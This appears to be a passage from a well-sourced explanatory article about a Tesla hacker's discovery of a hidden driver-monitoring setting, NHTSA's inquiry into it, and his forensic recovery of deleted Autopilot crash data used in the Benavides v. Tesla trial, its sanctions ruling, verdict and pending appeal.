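The Berlin doctoral students confirmed in December 2023 that the setting exists. Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* reported that they shared their discovery with Tesla. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* described the setting as an executive mode that switches off Autopilot's "safety feature". That description is broader than what greentheonly observed. He reported missing prompts, but according to CleanTechnica the car still gave forward collision warnings, and more than usual because it braked later.

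### The regulator's questions

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, and by June 2022 the investigation explicitly covered Tesla's driver monitoring. On 26 July 2023, six weeks after greentheonly's post, the agency's acting chief counsel, John Donaldson (2023), sent Tesla a special order about the setting. He did not name greentheonly, but he wrote that more drivers might try to activate the feature "now that the existence of this feature is known to the public".

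Donaldson made ten requests, several of them for information an outsider could not discover. He asked how many cars had the setting installed and how many had it active, with separate figures for Tesla's engineering cars and customers' cars. He asked why Tesla had put it in customers' cars, which owners were eligible, and whether Tesla planned to enable it more widely. He also demanded reports of any crashes or near misses with the setting on. A Tesla officer had to answer under oath by 25 August, and an incomplete answer could cost the company up to $26,315 a day.

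Donaldson worried that owners might be able to change the setting themselves. Greentheonly had shown only that someone with root access could do so, and nearly all owners lack it. His remark about remote control also raised the possibility that Tesla could switch off the prompts for drivers it chose. Electrek noted that a prominent Tesla enthusiast seemed, in the videos he posted, to get fewer prompts than most drivers, but it had no evidence that the setting was the reason. According to Futurism, Greentheonly told CNBC that nobody outside Tesla could know how many cars had the setting.

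Tesla met the deadline. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (2023) records that the company requested confidentiality for its entire response, so the agency has no public version. Tesla also had no immediate comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla ordered by regulators to address new issue over Autopilot* (2023). The public therefore knows that the setting exists and roughly what it does, but not how many people have driven with it or whether any of them crashed.

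In October 2023 NHTSA began a series of meetings with Tesla about its concerns over Autopilot's driver controls, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall. According to NHTSA, Tesla conceded that those controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised a five-part remedy. The recall came out of an investigation that had been running for almost two years when greentheonly posted about "Elon mode", and NHTSA's timeline does not link the recall to the post.

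## Recovering crash data for reporters and courts

In a March 2019 story mainly about privacy, CNBC reported that greentheonly and another researcher had found unencrypted data in a wrecked Model 3. The data included contacts from paired phones, recent destinations and video of the crash.

The next month a 2019 Model S on Autopilot killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida. Greentheonly later recovered that car's crash data for the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*. According to Kushner, it was the first case in which a jury held Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

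### What happened to the snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, as Insurance Journal (2026) recounts. His car ran the stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

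It also made the car save a collision snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, used court records and testimony to trace what happened to it:

1. The car automatically uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers.
2. Tesla's headquarters sent back an automated message confirming receipt.
3. The car "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion. Teslas do this routinely.
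4. Someone at Tesla probably deleted the copy in the company's central database at a later date.

Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* reports that Tesla's server logs showed the uploaded file in storage from 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida), two minutes after the crash.

The fourth step is less certain. David Shoemaker, a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team, offered it in a deposition as the most plausible explanation for the missing data. He thought it "very unlikely" that anyone had singled out this snapshot and supposed it was deleted with a large batch of files. But Tesla later admitted it had held the snapshot all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Both accounts could be true if the deletion removed the records Tesla's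 staff searched but left the files elsewhere on its servers.

The car's own copy survived because unlinking a file only removes its directory entry and frees its space for new data. The contents stay on the chip until the computer overwrites or clears them, which it can't do without power, so an unlinked file can last for years in an evidence room. Turning the computer on puts the file at risk. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering up the Autopilot computer starts automatic processes, which can include a software update, in the same storage that holds the snapshot.

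### The visit to the service centre

Tesla had powered up this computer within two months of the crash. Corporal David Riso, who led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation, had removed the Autopilot computer and the media control unit from the wreck. He testified that Ryan McCarthy, a Tesla lawyer, told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to write in a letter requesting data. McCarthy then arranged for him to take the computers to a Tesla service centre in Coral Gables on 19 June 2019.

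The technician there, Michael Calafell, had no training in forensic data recovery and had never downloaded data from an Autopilot computer, according to Kushner. Riso testified that he watched Calafell work for about 30 minutes and that Calafell then told him the file was corrupted. McCarthy later sent Riso phone and other infotainment data and one video from the front of the car. Riso closed the case more than a year after the crash without seeing the snapshot.

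Calafell signed a sworn declaration that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. In a deposition, Calafell said that he had not written the declaration and confirmed that he had done nothing to protect the data before connecting and powering up the computer. Moore told Kushner that the computers began overwriting their data the moment Calafell plugged them in. The snapshot had survived that start-up, but it might not survive another.

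### Tesla's denials

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister Neima, asked Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found front-camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

Kushner quotes a letter in which Tesla's outside lawyer, Thomas Branigan, denied that the company had received the snapshot and wrote that it "cannot produce an 'augmented' clip". Kushner dates the letter to November 2024 but mentions it before describing the recovery of the data, which took place that October. If the date is right, Tesla repeated its denial after the plaintiffs had a copy of the chip. That is consistent with the sanctions order, which records that Tesla still did not hand over the snapshot after the October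 inspection. The order also shows that Tesla had already taken this position before a hearing on 7 March 2024.

Greentheonly doubted Tesla's account before he had seen the chip. According to Kushner, he told Todd Poses, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, that the road had good enough mobile coverage for the upload. He also pointed out that the car sends its crash data as a single package, so if Tesla had received one video, it had received everything. Shoemaker later supported the second point, testifying that Tesla would have received either all of the data or none of it.

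### Copying the chip

The plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. Greentheonly strongly objected, telling Thadani and Siddiqui that this was "exactly the advice I would give" if he wanted to destroy the evidence. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on terms for him to extract the data.

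Greentheonly extracted the data directly from the memory chips at a joint inspection on 30 October 2024, with Tesla's representatives present. The extraction took five hours. Jason Lewis, a former Secret Service cybersecurity expert, checked that each step followed forensic protocol, then put forensic copies on four drives, one for each party. A forensic copy duplicates the whole chip, including space that the computer treats as empty, so it also captures unlinked files that have not yet been overwritten.

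Greentheonly opened one of the copies on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion, and a record that Tesla had confirmed receiving it. According to Electrek, Moore also recovered the snapshot's file name, its path on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A file on Tesla's server with the same checksum would almost certainly be the same snapshot.

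This is the best-documented of greentheonly's findings. An independent specialist watched him work, Tesla received an identical copy, and Tesla later conceded the main point. Tesla called the recovery methods "unconventional and untested" to explain why it had not tried them, but its lawyer later relied on the recovered data at trial.

Accounts differ on where the augmented video came from. Kushner implies that it was already on the chip. Thadani and Siddiqui report that greentheonly made it from the recovered data over the next few days, while Judge Beth Bloom's sanctions order credits the plaintiffs' experts. The last two accounts are compatible, since he was working for the plaintiffs. They also fit the order's description of Tesla's system, in which the car sends data and Tesla later makes augmented videos from it, so the chip probably held no finished video.

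### Less than two seconds

At a steady 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet per second. That makes it possible to put the main events in order:

| Event | Distance | Time before impact | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the stationary SUV | Over 350 feet | Over 3.8 seconds | Plaintiffs' claim, in the sanctions order |
| Video shows a vehicle detected | About 170 feet | About 1.9 seconds | Thadani and Siddiqui |
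| Car gives its final alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Kushner |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | About 116 feet | About 1.3 seconds | Thadani and Siddiqui |

McGee told police that he braked when he looked up, so the real times may be slightly longer.

A car that brakes hard, at 0.8 times the force of gravity, needs about 160 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the Tesla had braked the instant the video shows a vehicle, it would have stopped just short of the SUV. A driver who took one second to respond to a warning at that point would have hit the SUV, but at a lower speed.

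The radar figure would allow much more time, enough for automatic braking and possibly for a driver who responded quickly to a warning. But it comes from the plaintiffs' reading of separate log data, and a radar return from a stationary object does not prove that the software had recognised a vehicle in its path.

### What each side drew from the video

Tesla's trial lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors the data proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. His argument does not depend on the 170-foot figure, because an attentive driver could have seen the stop sign and flashing red light before the car identified the SUV. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said McGee had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.

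Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. In the video, the system detects the edge of the drivable area, the stop sign, the red light and the SUV, and at one point plans a path straight through the SUV. Kushner reports that the car gave no forward collision warning and did not brake automatically. Moore also testified that the car's map data marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, yet Autopilot stayed on. This supported the plaintiffs' broader case that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads.

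The accounts of the warnings conflict. Electrek, working from the trial transcripts, reports no record of a "Take Over Immediately" alert. Kushner describes one in the final seconds. Tesla's motion lists an audible alert to hold the wheel and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including a notice that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. These alerts could have prompted McGee to pay attention, but none warned him of the parked SUV ahead.

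Tesla's main technical reply was that it had designed emergency braking and collision warnings for rear-end collisions in the same lane. It argued that extending them to objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and needless braking. Its corporate representative, Eloy Rubio Blanco, confirmed at trial that in 2019 automatic emergency braking would not operate in a T-junction collision.

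After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected a white truck against a bright sky. In the Key Largo case, the recovered data narrowed the dispute by showing that the software had detected the SUV. The jury had to decide whether the software's failure to respond was a defect or a reasonable limit on what the car could do.

### Did Tesla hide the data?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat Autopilot as defective and unreasonably dangerous.

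Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. It normally lists each snapshot under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then separates the files and stores them under a second number for the trip. Its staff searched for both numbers, found neither and concluded that the snapshot had never arrived. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

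In her order of 14 April 2025, Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intended to avoid producing the data. She wrote that Tesla could have searched more carefully and called its failure to find the snapshot in time "negligent". She refused the severe penalties, partly because the plaintiffs now had everything they had requested and three months to prepare for trial. But she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the augmented video.

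Bloom's finding is the best available answer on intent, though it does not prove that nobody at Tesla acted deliberately. The plaintiffs had to meet a very high standard for the penalties they wanted, and Calafell later changed part of his account at trial. An October 2025 order punishing Tesla for "willful" violations apparently came from a different Florida lawsuit, although a July 2026 Electrek article attributes it to the trial judge in this case. Bloom reached the opposite conclusion in her ruling on the Key Largo data.

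### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

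Greentheonly did not testify, so jurors learned of his findings from the video and from expert witnesses. They also heard a great deal about how Tesla had handled the data. In its post-trial motion, Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about this and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had presented the missing snapshot as "consciousness of guilt". By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled during the trial that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs use it in closing to argue that the car was defective. Tesla also quoted Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up".

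A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". But neither that person nor Cummings sat on the jury, and Tesla had an interest in blaming evidence it wanted a new court to exclude.

The jury also had grounds for holding Tesla liable that did not depend on the dispute. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that McGee's car had temporarily locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, and that each time he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. Jurors still placed two-thirds of the fault on him, which suggests that anger at Tesla did not determine the whole verdict. The dispute is more likely to have increased the punitive damages, which made up most of the award, but the verdict does not show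 by how much.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom on 29 August 2025 to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for leaving out features that were not standard in 2019 and will discourage companies from developing safer products. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief opposing the punitive award on the ground that Tesla had done nothing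 reprehensible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed the company.

The appeal could greatly reduce the award without changing the finding of fault. Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, or at least limits them to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

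The two questions in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief concern product liability and the size of the punitive award, so the court could decide for Tesla on either without rejecting the data greentheonly recovered. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

### Later cases

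Greentheonly and Lewis have continued to work together on crash investigations, including that of the fatal Illinois crash. The data from that car, a 2025 model, may be hard to recover. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui in 2025 that Tesla had tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a new crash like the one in Key Largo.

Poses has also advised on cases in several states, according to Kushner. One concerns five police officers near Houston who were injured in 2021 when a drunk driver using Autopilot hit their parked vehicles. Kushner's article, first published by Business Insider, originally mentioned a court filing in which the officers' lawyers alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data. The lawyers later told Business Insider they had learned that Tesla had not deleted the data, and the outlet corrected the article.
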